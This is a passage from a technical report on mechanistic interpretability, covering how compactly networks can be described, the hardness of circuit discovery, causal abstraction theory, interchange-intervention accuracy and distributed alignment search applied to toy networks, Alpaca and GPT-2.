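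Real language models learn from text rather than random digits. Morris and colleagues mention an eight-billion-parameter model whose training text takes up about seven terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. Their experiments with ordinary text suggest that once the data exceeds a network's capacity, the network memorises less about individual examples and starts to learn reusable patterns. It might be possible to describe those patterns briefly.

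A lot of useful knowledge is arbitrary. For example, no general rule implies that the capital of Texas is Austin. But a person with an atlas can easily follow the steps that Anthropic found in Claude, from city to state to capital. That description is short because it explains how the network combines the facts but omits the facts, which the person can look up in the atlas.

A short description of a large network has to be relative to a task, such as naming capitals, and to a level of detail, such as the network's top answer but not the probability it gives to every other word. The question of whether a network has a simple high-level model is incomplete without both.

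Even when a task has a short rule, a network may not use it. Basareh and colleagues also trained networks on facts with some structure. In one dataset every relation was symmetric, as with siblings, and in another some facts followed from two others, as when someone's mother's parent is their grandparent. When the researchers tuned the training settings thoroughly, the structured facts needed smaller networks than random facts did, except in the smallest datasets. When they tuned only two settings, the structured facts needed networks just as large, so these networks had apparently memorised facts they could have derived. Only evidence from inside a network can establish whether it uses the rule or has memorised the facts.

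### Short algorithms and long lists of tricks

The best-known short algorithm in a network comes from a toy example. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind chatbots, to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. A clock adds hours modulo 12. At nine o'clock the hour hand is at 270 degrees, and adding five hours turns it another 150 degrees, to 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

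The network used much the same method. It represented each number $a$ by the sine and cosine of an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and combined two numbers with a standard identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gave each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. With a single frequency $w$, some wrong answers score nearly as high as the correct one, so the network added up the scores for five frequencies. The network failed when the researchers removed those five frequencies, but still worked when they removed all the others.

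A few lines of trigonometry describe a network with many thousands of parameters. But the task is tiny, it has an exact mathematical solution, and the network did nothing else. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class this work among studies of toy models.

Language models, which learn arithmetic as one skill among many, look messier. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) examined several, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, and found that they reached correct answers by combining many simple heuristics rather than following a single procedure. Individual neurons each detected a simple pattern, such as the answer lying within a certain range, and raised the scores of the answers that fit.

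*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied some of the same models but reports that they place numbers along a helix and add them by a version of the clock method. The two accounts might be compatible, since a neuron that responds to a range of answers could be part of a rotation. Still, a person simulating the network would find one formula much easier to use than hundreds of heuristics. The disagreement also shows how hard it is to tell which description is right, even for a skill as simple as addition.

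Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, falls somewhere between the two. It gives a compact description of how the model adds, with one path for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit. But Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and that they needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind even a prompt of tens of words.

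These studies support the claim that some behaviours of large networks have short descriptions, but they don't show what proportion do. Researchers tend to choose tasks like arithmetic because they expect to find structure there, so the published cases probably overstate how much of a network can be described briefly.

### Finding a description that exists

Even if a short description exists, it may be very hard to find. Computer scientists have proved several results about this difficulty, but not all of them apply to a forward pass.

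Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, study simplified models of the brain in which each neuron is on or off depending on which of its neighbours were on a moment earlier. They prove that deciding whether a given output neuron will ever switch on is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Finding the smallest set of neurons that preserves a behaviour is at least as hard.

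These results depend on loops. A hundred neurons can be in $2^{100}$ states, so a circuit with loops might run for a huge number of steps before it repeats a state. Sharma and Srivastava note that simulating a loop-free circuit is easy by comparison. A forward pass has no loops, so their theorem doesn't give us reason to think that single predictions are beyond explanation. It may be more relevant to systems that feed their own output back in without a fixed limit.

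In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study loop-free networks directly. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons, and call it sufficient if, with all the other neurons switched off, it still gives the same output as the whole network. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit only has to match the network on a single input. We can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem remains hard if the network is shallower, or if we accept a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest.

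If the circuit has to match the network on *every* input, the problem falls into a class that computer scientists believe is even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit could require searching through all possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test dataset often fail on other inputs.

They also identify an easier goal, which is to find a working circuit with one neuron that it is known to need. Suppose someone switches off neurons in a fixed order. The network gives its usual output when none are off, but not when all of them are. Repeatedly halving the interval therefore leads to a point where the circuit still works but would fail if the next neuron were switched off. This takes about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. The circuit may also contain any number of neurons that it doesn't need.

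More thorough pruning has a similar weakness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates it with a toy network that combines the outputs of six parts with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first part outputs $x_2$, and the second and third both output $x_1$. Together these three form a circuit that gives the network's correct output, $x_2$, and removing any one of them makes the output wrong. But the second and third cancel each other out, so removing both leaves the first part, which gives the correct output on its own. A researcher who only tried removing one part at a time might wrongly conclude that all three are essential.

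Hadad and colleagues also used verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a small region around given images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling became unfaithful after even tiny changes to the input. The networks were standard vision models from verification research, far smaller than a large language model.

All of these hardness results describe the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their theorems also concern searches that start from the neurons and look for the smallest set that works. Researchers can instead start by guessing the algorithm, as someone who knows trigonometry might guess the clock method. Testing one guess on a chosen set of inputs can take much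 less computation than searching through every subset of neurons, but it works only if somebody has thought of the right algorithm.

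## When is a high-level causal model faithful to a network?

When researchers guess a network's algorithm, they usually call the resulting high-level model faithful if changing something inside the network has the same effect as making the matching change in the model. Making this definition precise requires two translations, one for the network's states and one for the changes researchers make to it.

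### Translating states and interventions

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates both translations with an election. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, one for each person's vote and one for the total number of yes votes. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but replaces the voters with three groups of 33. It records only how many people in each group voted yes, and which side won.

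A function called $\tau$ (tau) translates a complete low-level state into a high-level state by adding up the yes votes in each group and working out the winner. This discards a lot of detail, such as which 20 people in a group voted yes.

A second function, $\omega$ (omega), translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. For example, fixing all 33 votes in the first group, 25 for yes and 8 for no, corresponds to setting that group's total to 25. Fixing just one person's vote has no high-level counterpart, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 votes. In such cases $\omega$ is undefined, and the high-level model doesn't have to reproduce the intervention's effects.

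In a neural network, activations take the place of voters, and a high-level variable such as "the subtotal of $x$ and $y$" takes the place of a group. The translation, called the alignment map, specifies which activations hold the subtotal and which of their values stand for which number. Researchers have to propose this map along with the high-level model.

### Two routes to the same state

Suppose the three groups would normally cast 20, 14 and 12 yes votes. That makes 46, and the proposition fails because it needs 50. Someone then fixes the first group's votes so that 25 of them are yes. There are two ways to work out what happens in high-level terms:

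- Intervene and then translate: fix the 33 individual votes, run the low-level model to get a total of 51, and apply $\tau$. The groups' totals are 25, 14 and 12, and the proposition passes.
- Translate and then intervene: set the first group's total to 25 in the high-level model and run that. The totals are again 25, 14 and 12, and the proposition passes.

The high-level model is an exact abstraction if the two routes always agree. Write $\mathcal{N}_i(x)$ for the complete state of the network $\mathcal{N}$ when it runs on input $x$ under intervention $i$, and use the same notation for the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. The condition is

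$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_i(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. (On the right, $\tau$ translates only the input.)

Mathematicians usually draw this as a square. The top left corner is an intervention on the network, and the top arrow, $\omega$, leads to the matching high-level intervention at the top right. The side arrows represent running each model, so the bottom corners are the resulting states. The bottom arrow, $\tau$, leads from the network's state to the high-level one. The square "commutes" if going down and then across always gives the same result as going across and then down. Unlike Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition on blocks of cells, this condition also requires the two models to match under interventions.

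Some translations can't satisfy the condition, whatever rules the high-level model has. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues give a medical example in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some diet experiments found that raising it increased heart disease and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can change the total by the same amount, so no rule that starts from the total can predict the effects of both. The mistake is in $\tau$, which adds together two quantities that need separate variables.

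### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the commuting condition under the name "exact transformation". Their models are probabilistic, so the two sides of the equation are probability distributions instead of single states. They also placed two requirements on $\omega$. First, every high-level intervention must match at least one low-level intervention, so that "raise the temperature" corresponds to something a person could do to the molecules. Second, if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, the high-level interventions they map to must not conflict.

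Beckers and Halpern objected that this definition is too permissive. Suppose two models each allow only one intervention, which is to do nothing, and each has only one starting condition with nonzero probability. Then each model is an exact transformation of the other, even if they have nothing in common, because $\tau$ can map every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other.

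A free choice of $\omega$ can also hide a real difference between models. Another of their examples compares two models, each with two switches. In one, the second switch copies the first, and in the other, the switches are independent. Suppose experimenters may set only the first switch in the copying model, and may only set both switches to the same position in the independent one. An $\omega$ that pairs up these interventions then makes the models look equivalent.

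Beckers and Halpern therefore tightened the definition. They derive $\omega$ from $\tau$ instead of letting people choose it. They require every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state, and the condition to hold whatever the probabilities of the starting conditions. What they call a strong abstraction must also have a matching low-level intervention for every possible high-level intervention.

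Their strictest version, constructive abstraction, restricts the form of $\tau$. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping clusters, one for each high-level variable, and possibly a leftover cluster that the high-level model ignores. Each high-level variable's value depends only on its own cluster, just as each group's total in the election depends only on that group's votes.

Strong abstractions are often constructive, and Beckers and Halpern conjectured that they always are, given "a few minor technical conditions". *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive. Beckers and Halpern didn't specify the conditions, so it's debatable whether these examples refute the conjecture.

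Requiring that clusters don't overlap is a serious limitation. Beckers and Halpern describe a moving object with a mass, a velocity and a height, and a high-level model that has only its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass. A 2 kg object moving at 3 metres per second at a height of 1 metre has 9 joules of kinetic energy and 19.62 joules of potential energy. Setting the mass to 4 kg doubles both. But the same intervention on an object with a different speed and height gives different energies, so "set the mass to 4 kg" has no single match in the high-level model. The two models are consistent only if no intervention changes the mass on its own.

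The same difficulty arises in neural networks when one neuron contributes to several concepts. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues took constructive abstraction as their standard for explaining networks, with a separate group of neurons for each high-level variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later extended the theory to variables that are spread across the same neurons. They first describe the activations in new coordinates, in which each high-level variable has its own cluster, and then apply the constructive definition to the redescribed network.

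### Why outputs aren't enough

A network that adds three numbers could add $x$ and $y$ first and then $z$, or $y$ and $z$ first and then $x$. High-level models of these two methods give the same output for every input, so input-output tests cannot distinguish them.

An intervention can test which sum a network holds at a given place. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a certain place in it holds $x + y$. Researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the value at that place with the one it has when the input is 4, 5 and 7. The network outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the place held $y + z$ instead, the output would be 1 + 12 = 13.

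Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that the same problem affects tests of language models' abilities. One researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard tests of understanding that another person has a false belief. When another researcher made small changes to the questions that kept the required inference the same, the models did significantly worse. The original scores could have come from understanding beliefs or from memorising patterns in similar questions.

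Reading information out of the activations doesn't show that a high-level model is faithful either. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to detect some fact from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but this doesn't mean that the pond uses the word for anything. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

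### Interchange interventions

The experiment with the adding network was an interchange intervention. This kind of experiment runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the value that part has on a second input, the source. In the example, the base was (1, 2, 3) and the source was (4, 5, 7).

If $Z$ is the part of a model $\mathcal{M}$ that researchers replace, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source, then the result is

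$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, b, s, Z) = \text{the output of } \mathcal{M} \text{ on } b \text{ when } Z \text{ has the value it takes on } s.$$

Researchers do this in both models. In the high-level model they replace the value of a variable $V$, and in the network they replace the activations $\Pi(V)$ that the alignment map assigns to $V$. The test succeeds if

$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big).$$

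Here $\kappa$ (kappa) turns the network's numerical output into an answer, for example by choosing the token with the highest score.

When researchers use values from real inputs, they only need to say where the subtotal is, without working out in advance which pattern of activations means "subtotal 9". Whatever pattern appears there on the input (4, 5, 7) stands for 9, because the high-level model's subtotal on that input is 9. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that this can go wrong if two inputs produce exactly the same pattern but have different subtotals. The translation would then be contradictory, and no abstraction could hold under that alignment.

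Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these tests that succeed. If there are $n$ possible inputs, there are $n^2$ ordered pairs of a base and a source, and the accuracy for a variable $V$ is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The order matters because swapping the roles of base and source gives a different experiment. With several high-level variables, researchers can average over them.

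### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* gives an example small enough to check by hand. It is another AND network, with different numbers:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2$$
$$h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.50x_2$$
$$o = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

A positive $o$ means true. The network is right on all four inputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $o$ | Output |
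|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |

The high-level model has variables $V_1$ and $V_2$, which copy the first and second inputs respectively, and it outputs true if both are true. The alignment map pairs $V_1$ with $h_1$ and $V_2$ with $h_2$. This looks reasonable because $h_1$ depends mainly on the first input and $h_2$ mainly on the second.

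Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and replace the first variable in each model.

1. In the high-level model, $V_1$ is true on the source, and $V_2$ is true on the base. With both true, the output is true.
2. In the network, $h_1$ is 0.45 on the source, and $h_2$ is 0.50 on the base. The output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which is false.

The two routes around the square give different results. If researchers intervene on the network and then translate the result, they get "$V_1$ true, $V_2$ true, output false", which contradicts the high-level model's only nontrivial rule.

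There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to replace, so there are 32 possible swaps. Six of them fail:

| Replaced | Base | Source | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $o$ | Network | High-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | false | true |
| $h_1$ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | false | true |
| $h_1$ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | false | true |
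| $h_2$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | false | true |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | false | true |
| $h_2$ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | false | true |

The IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%.

That number overstates how well the high-level model matches the network. The model predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always output "false" would score 75%. It predicts "true" for the other eight, but the network outputs "true" for only two of them. In both, the base and the source are the same input, (1, 1), so the swap changes nothing. No swap changes the network's answer from false to true, although the high-level model predicts that four will.

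In another way, the score is too low. Four of the six failures are outputs of exactly zero. If zero counted as true, the IIA would rise to 93.75%, and the network would still give the same answers on all four ordinary inputs. Small details of how researchers read the output can evidently change the score a lot, at least in a network this small.

One step of a training method that penalises failed swaps repairs the network. The new weights are 0.5012 and 0.05 for $h_1$, and 0.05 and 0.5512 for $h_2$. The output becomes $1.0231h_1 + 1.0256h_2 - 0.9488$. The swap worked through above now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 = 0.13, which counts as true, and all 32 swaps succeed. So two networks can give the same answer to every input, but the same high-level model, under the same alignment map, can be exact for one and wrong about almost a fifth of the swaps for the other.

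A swap may also fail because the alignment map is wrong, even if the high-level model is right, as in the AND network from the start of the report. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false, although the high-level model predicts true. Two of the 32 swaps fail in this way. But Geiger, Wu and colleagues observe that the network's first layer just rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ equals $x_1$ and $-0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$ equals $x_2$. If researchers swap these combinations instead of $h_1$ and $h_2$, every test succeeds. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such combinations automatically.

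### What an exact abstraction allows a person to infer

If a high-level model is exact, a person can reason with it and ignore the network. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of heating a gas. Someone could work out how each molecule's motion changes and then calculate the new temperature and pressure. With an exact high-level model, they can calculate both directly from the heating and will get the same answer.

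For a neural network, this justifies three kinds of inference. A person who steps through the high-level model can conclude that the network will give the same output. They can also say what the network would have done if an intermediate value had been different, which Beisbart's super-scientist Susan could not do. Finally, they can interpret the activations. In the repaired network, it's fair to say that $h_1$ represents whether the first input is true, because it has the effects that such a representation should have.

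Each inference holds only for the inputs and interventions that the definition covers. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that all of their examples of exact transformations would stop being exact if they allowed a larger set of interventions. An exact model also omits whatever $\tau$ discards. If $\kappa$ keeps only the network's top answer, the high-level model doesn't show whether the network gave that answer a probability of 99% or 51%.

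### What an approximate abstraction allows

Exact abstraction is rare in large networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a graded version, which requires three choices: a measure of how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a way to summarise the results. With the average as the summary, the degree of abstraction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathcal{N}_i),\ \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big],$$

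where $P$ is the distribution and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity. The input is left out of the notation here because setting it can count as part of the intervention. IIA is the special case in which the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), an earlier treatment, summarises the distances between the two sides by their maximum instead of their average. By that standard, a high-level model that gives one wrong output in a million swaps is as bad as one that is wrong every time. An average, however, can hide a rare but disastrous failure. The average is more useful for finding out what usually happens, and the maximum for ruling out a particular behaviour.

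*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposes that the higher the IIA, the more "license" people have to reason about the high-level model instead of the network. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but every prediction is safe only when the model is exact, with an IIA of 100%. An IIA of 90% means that a swap chosen at random, in the same way as the tested ones, has a 90% chance of matching. We can't infer from it whether any particular swap will match, and the failures may all involve the same few inputs.

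An IIA of 90% doesn't mean that a person would predict 90% of the network's ordinary outputs, either. An ordinary run is a swap in which the base and the source are the same input. Such swaps make up four of the 16 pairs in the AND example, but only one in 10,000 when there are 10,000 inputs. The AND network's high-level model predicted every ordinary output correctly, although its IIA was 81.25%. In principle, a high-level model could also do worse on ordinary runs than on other swaps. Anyone who plans to use a high-level model for forward simulation should measure both its IIA and its accuracy on ordinary runs.

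*Approximate Causal Abstraction* proves that when each high-level variable has its own cluster, as in constructive abstraction, a high-level model that is approximate for a low-level model is exact for an altered version of it, which the original approximates. In the example of the two AND networks, the high-level model is exact for the repaired network, whose parameters all differ from the original's by less than 0.06. A person who simulates an approximate high-level model is therefore reasoning correctly, but about a different network. Their conclusions hold for the original network wherever the two networks agree, but they can't tell where that is from an IIA score alone.

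### Conditions that IIA leaves unchecked

Even an IIA of 100% doesn't guarantee that a high-level model meets the full definition, because the commuting condition compares the values of all the high-level variables and IIA compares only outputs. Suppose a high-level model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Researchers replace the activations for Dallas with those for Oakland, and the network answers "Sacramento". This counts as a success even if the network used a memorised link from Oakland to Sacramento and the activations for the state still represent Texas. Swapping the state's activations too would probably expose this, so it helps to test every variable in the high-level model.

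Testing the variables one at a time can still miss failures that appear only when several change together. Suppose a network stores the same yes-or-no fact in four places and answers yes if at least three of them hold a yes, while the high-level model answers yes if at least two do. Replacing any one of the four leaves either at least three yeses or at most one, so the network and the high-level model always agree. Replacing two can leave exactly two yeses, and then they disagree. Testing combinations takes many more tests. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a small task in which each input has four shapes, each of one of three kinds, which gives 81 inputs. Swapping one variable takes a base input and one source input, which gives 6,561 pairs, while swapping two takes a base and two sources, which gives 531,441 combinations. They could check all of these by computer for a small network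 they had built by hand. Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers test a random sample.

IIA also covers only activations that some input produces. Lorenz and Tull (2026) show in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that passing every possible interchange test, including tests on several variables at once, amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to those activations. The repaired AND network has an IIA of 100%, but the high-level model fails for some other activations. None of the network's four inputs makes $h_1$ equal to 0.35, but a researcher could set it to that value. The output is then −0.03 (false) for the input (0, 1) and 0.03 (true) for (1, 1). The second input is true in both cases, so both outputs should equal the value of $V_1$ that 0.35 represents. Because the outputs differ, 0.35 can't represent either true or false.

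Beckers and Halpern require $\tau$ to be defined for every value, while Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow it to be undefined for values that never occur. The looser rule seems fine for predicting what a network will do with ordinary inputs, because undefined values such as 0.35 will never come up. It's riskier for people who want to control a network by pushing its activations to new values, because those values may fall outside the range in which anyone has tested the high-level model.

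The definition also doesn't limit how complicated the alignment map can be, and with a complicated enough map, even a high-level model that explains nothing can count as faithful.

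## How are such models found and tested in language models?

Before running an interchange test, researchers have to specify which activations represent which high-level variable. In a toy network they can try $h_1$, then $h_2$, then a mixture of the two. In a language model, each token has thousands of activations in every layer, and one variable may depend on many of them at once, so checking candidates one by one would take far too long. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to automate the search. The researcher still writes the high-level model, but DAS finds the activations that best match it using gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections also used to train networks.

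### Distributed alignment search, step by step

1. Choose a high-level model and one of its variables, $V$. Choose a place in the network, such as one layer at one token, and a number of dimensions, $k$.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations at that place, $h_b$ and $h_s$.
3. Rotate both sets of activations with a matrix $R$. This describes the same activations in new coordinates, each of which can mix many neurons.
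4. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
5. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
6. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction for the same swap.
7. Adjust $R$ slightly to make the predicted answer more probable, then repeat with other pairs of inputs. The network's own parameters never change.

Steps 3 to 5 replace $h_b$ with

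$$h' = R^{\top}\big((I-P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big),$$

where $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, $I$ leaves every coordinate as it is, and $R^{\top}$ undoes the rotation. The quantity that step 7 reduces, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{b,\,s} \log p\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives, after the swap, to the high-level model's answer. A pair adds nothing to the loss if that probability is 1, and adds more as the probability falls.

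The first AND network, whose first layer rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, has only two activations, so $R$ is set by a single angle. Swapping $h_1$ itself corresponds to an angle of zero. Both swaps below start from the base (0, 1) and replace the first variable with its value from a source where $x_1$ is true. The high-level model predicts "true" each time, so both outputs should be positive.

| Angle | Output with source (1, 1) | Output with source (1, 0) |
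|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.09 |

A search that starts at zero has to increase the angle to fix the first swap, but the second swap fails if the angle gets too large.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural high-level model checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100% on its training data, while the best alignment found by searching groups of whole neurons reached 60%. An alternative high-level model that stored only the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance.

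A perfect IIA can be misleading, as their second experiment shows. They used BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace that seemed to store whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation, inside that subspace, isolated the identity of one of the words with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace apparently stored the identities of both words, which the network had not yet compared. A second rotation failed in the network that compares pairs, so that network does seem to store whether a pair matches.

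### Alpaca and the price range

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They knew of no earlier work that had tested causal abstractions in a large general-purpose model. Alpaca has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so $R$ has 16.8 million entries. Ordinary DAS would also need a separate run for each value of $k$ tested. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns $k$ along with the rotation. It starts with a blurred boundary between the coordinates it swaps and those it keeps, and sharpens the boundary during training.

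Alpaca's task was to say yes if an amount of money fell within a given range, and otherwise no. The best-known of the high-level models they tested has two Boolean variables, meaning variables that are either true or false:

- $L$ is true if the amount is at least the lower bound.
- $U$ is true if the amount is at most the upper bound.
- The output is "Yes" if $L$ and $U$ are both true, and "No" otherwise.

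Anyone can simulate this model. If the range is $2.00 to $6.00 and the amount is $7.50, then $L$ is true, $U$ is false and the answer is "No". A source input with a range of $3.00 to $8.00 and an amount of $5.00 makes both variables true. Replacing $U$ in the first case with its value from the source should change the answer to "Yes", although $7.50 is still more than $6.00.

Wu and colleagues compared this model with three others that also solve the task perfectly. The last column gives the approximate score when they used a random rotation instead of a learned one.

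| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ only | 90% | 50% |
| $L$ and $U$ | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | 60% |

The two models that check boundaries clearly fit better. Their variables appeared about a third of the way through the network, at tokens a little after the amount, and in later layers at the final token, where Alpaca produces its answer. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the activations at its location.

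A rotation with 16.8 million entries might fit the training examples by accident, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the alignments transferred. They learned an alignment for $L$ with the range $5.49 to $8.49, then used it unchanged with the range $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. The alignment for $L$ and $U$ scored 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". As a control, they ran Boundless DAS on a network of the same size with random parameters. Its IIA reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% on every transfer test. The transfer results are therefore better evidence that Alpaca uses these variables than the original score is.

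Alpaca answered only 85% of the questions correctly, though Wu and colleagues had left out very narrow and very wide ranges, where it made more mistakes. The high-level model is always right, so a person simulating it would predict about 85% of Alpaca's answers and miss every error. Someone who knew nothing about the experiment could do equally well by answering the questions correctly. The swaps add evidence about how Alpaca gets its answers, but this evidence is incomplete because the high-level model doesn't describe how Alpaca compares two numbers.

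### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

A network might also be partway between two high-level models. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It learned to answer all 1,000 possible inputs correctly. They then used DAS to search every layer for seven possible variables: each of the numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, each sum of two of them, and the total.

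Up to layer 4, researchers could isolate each of the three numbers, so the network hadn't started adding. By layer 11, they could isolate only the total. In between, the scores changed gradually. Of the sums of two numbers, $x + y$ fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at $y$ can use $x$ but not $z$. But no layer exactly matched "add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$".

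The total had an IIA of 100% in every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. If a subspace carries everything about the input that affects the answer, swapping it will always produce the source's answer, even if the network has not yet computed the total. Pîslar and colleagues call this high-level model trivial because it treats the network as a black box.

They concluded that the middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs, and proposed combining several high-level models. In a combined model, some inputs might follow "add $x$ and $y$ first" and others "add $y$ and $z$ first", with the trivial model covering the rest. They call the share of inputs that a nontrivial model covers the *strength* of the explanation, and use IIA to measure its faithfulness. Strength and faithfulness trade off. Assigning every input to the trivial model makes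 the explanation perfectly faithful but reduces its strength to zero, while assigning every input to "add $x$ and $y$ first" makes the strength 100% but lowers the IIA.

In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 90% or more. Their second task was to work out whether a short logical expression was true, and there were 64 possible expressions. When they required an IIA of 100%, single models covered at most about half of the expressions, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the requirement to 80%, single models covered all 64, so combining them no longer helped.

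Combined models are harder to simulate because a person also has to know which rule applies to which input. The search that sorts the inputs produces a list, which may not follow a simple pattern. Someone could easily look up 64 expressions, but a table of 1,000 sums would be longer than the addition it is supposed to explain.

### Benchmark results for models with up to eight billion parameters

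Studies are hard to compare because each uses its own task and input pairs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), a shared set of tasks, input pairs and high-level models. The largest network they tested, Llama-3.1 8B, has eight billion parameters.

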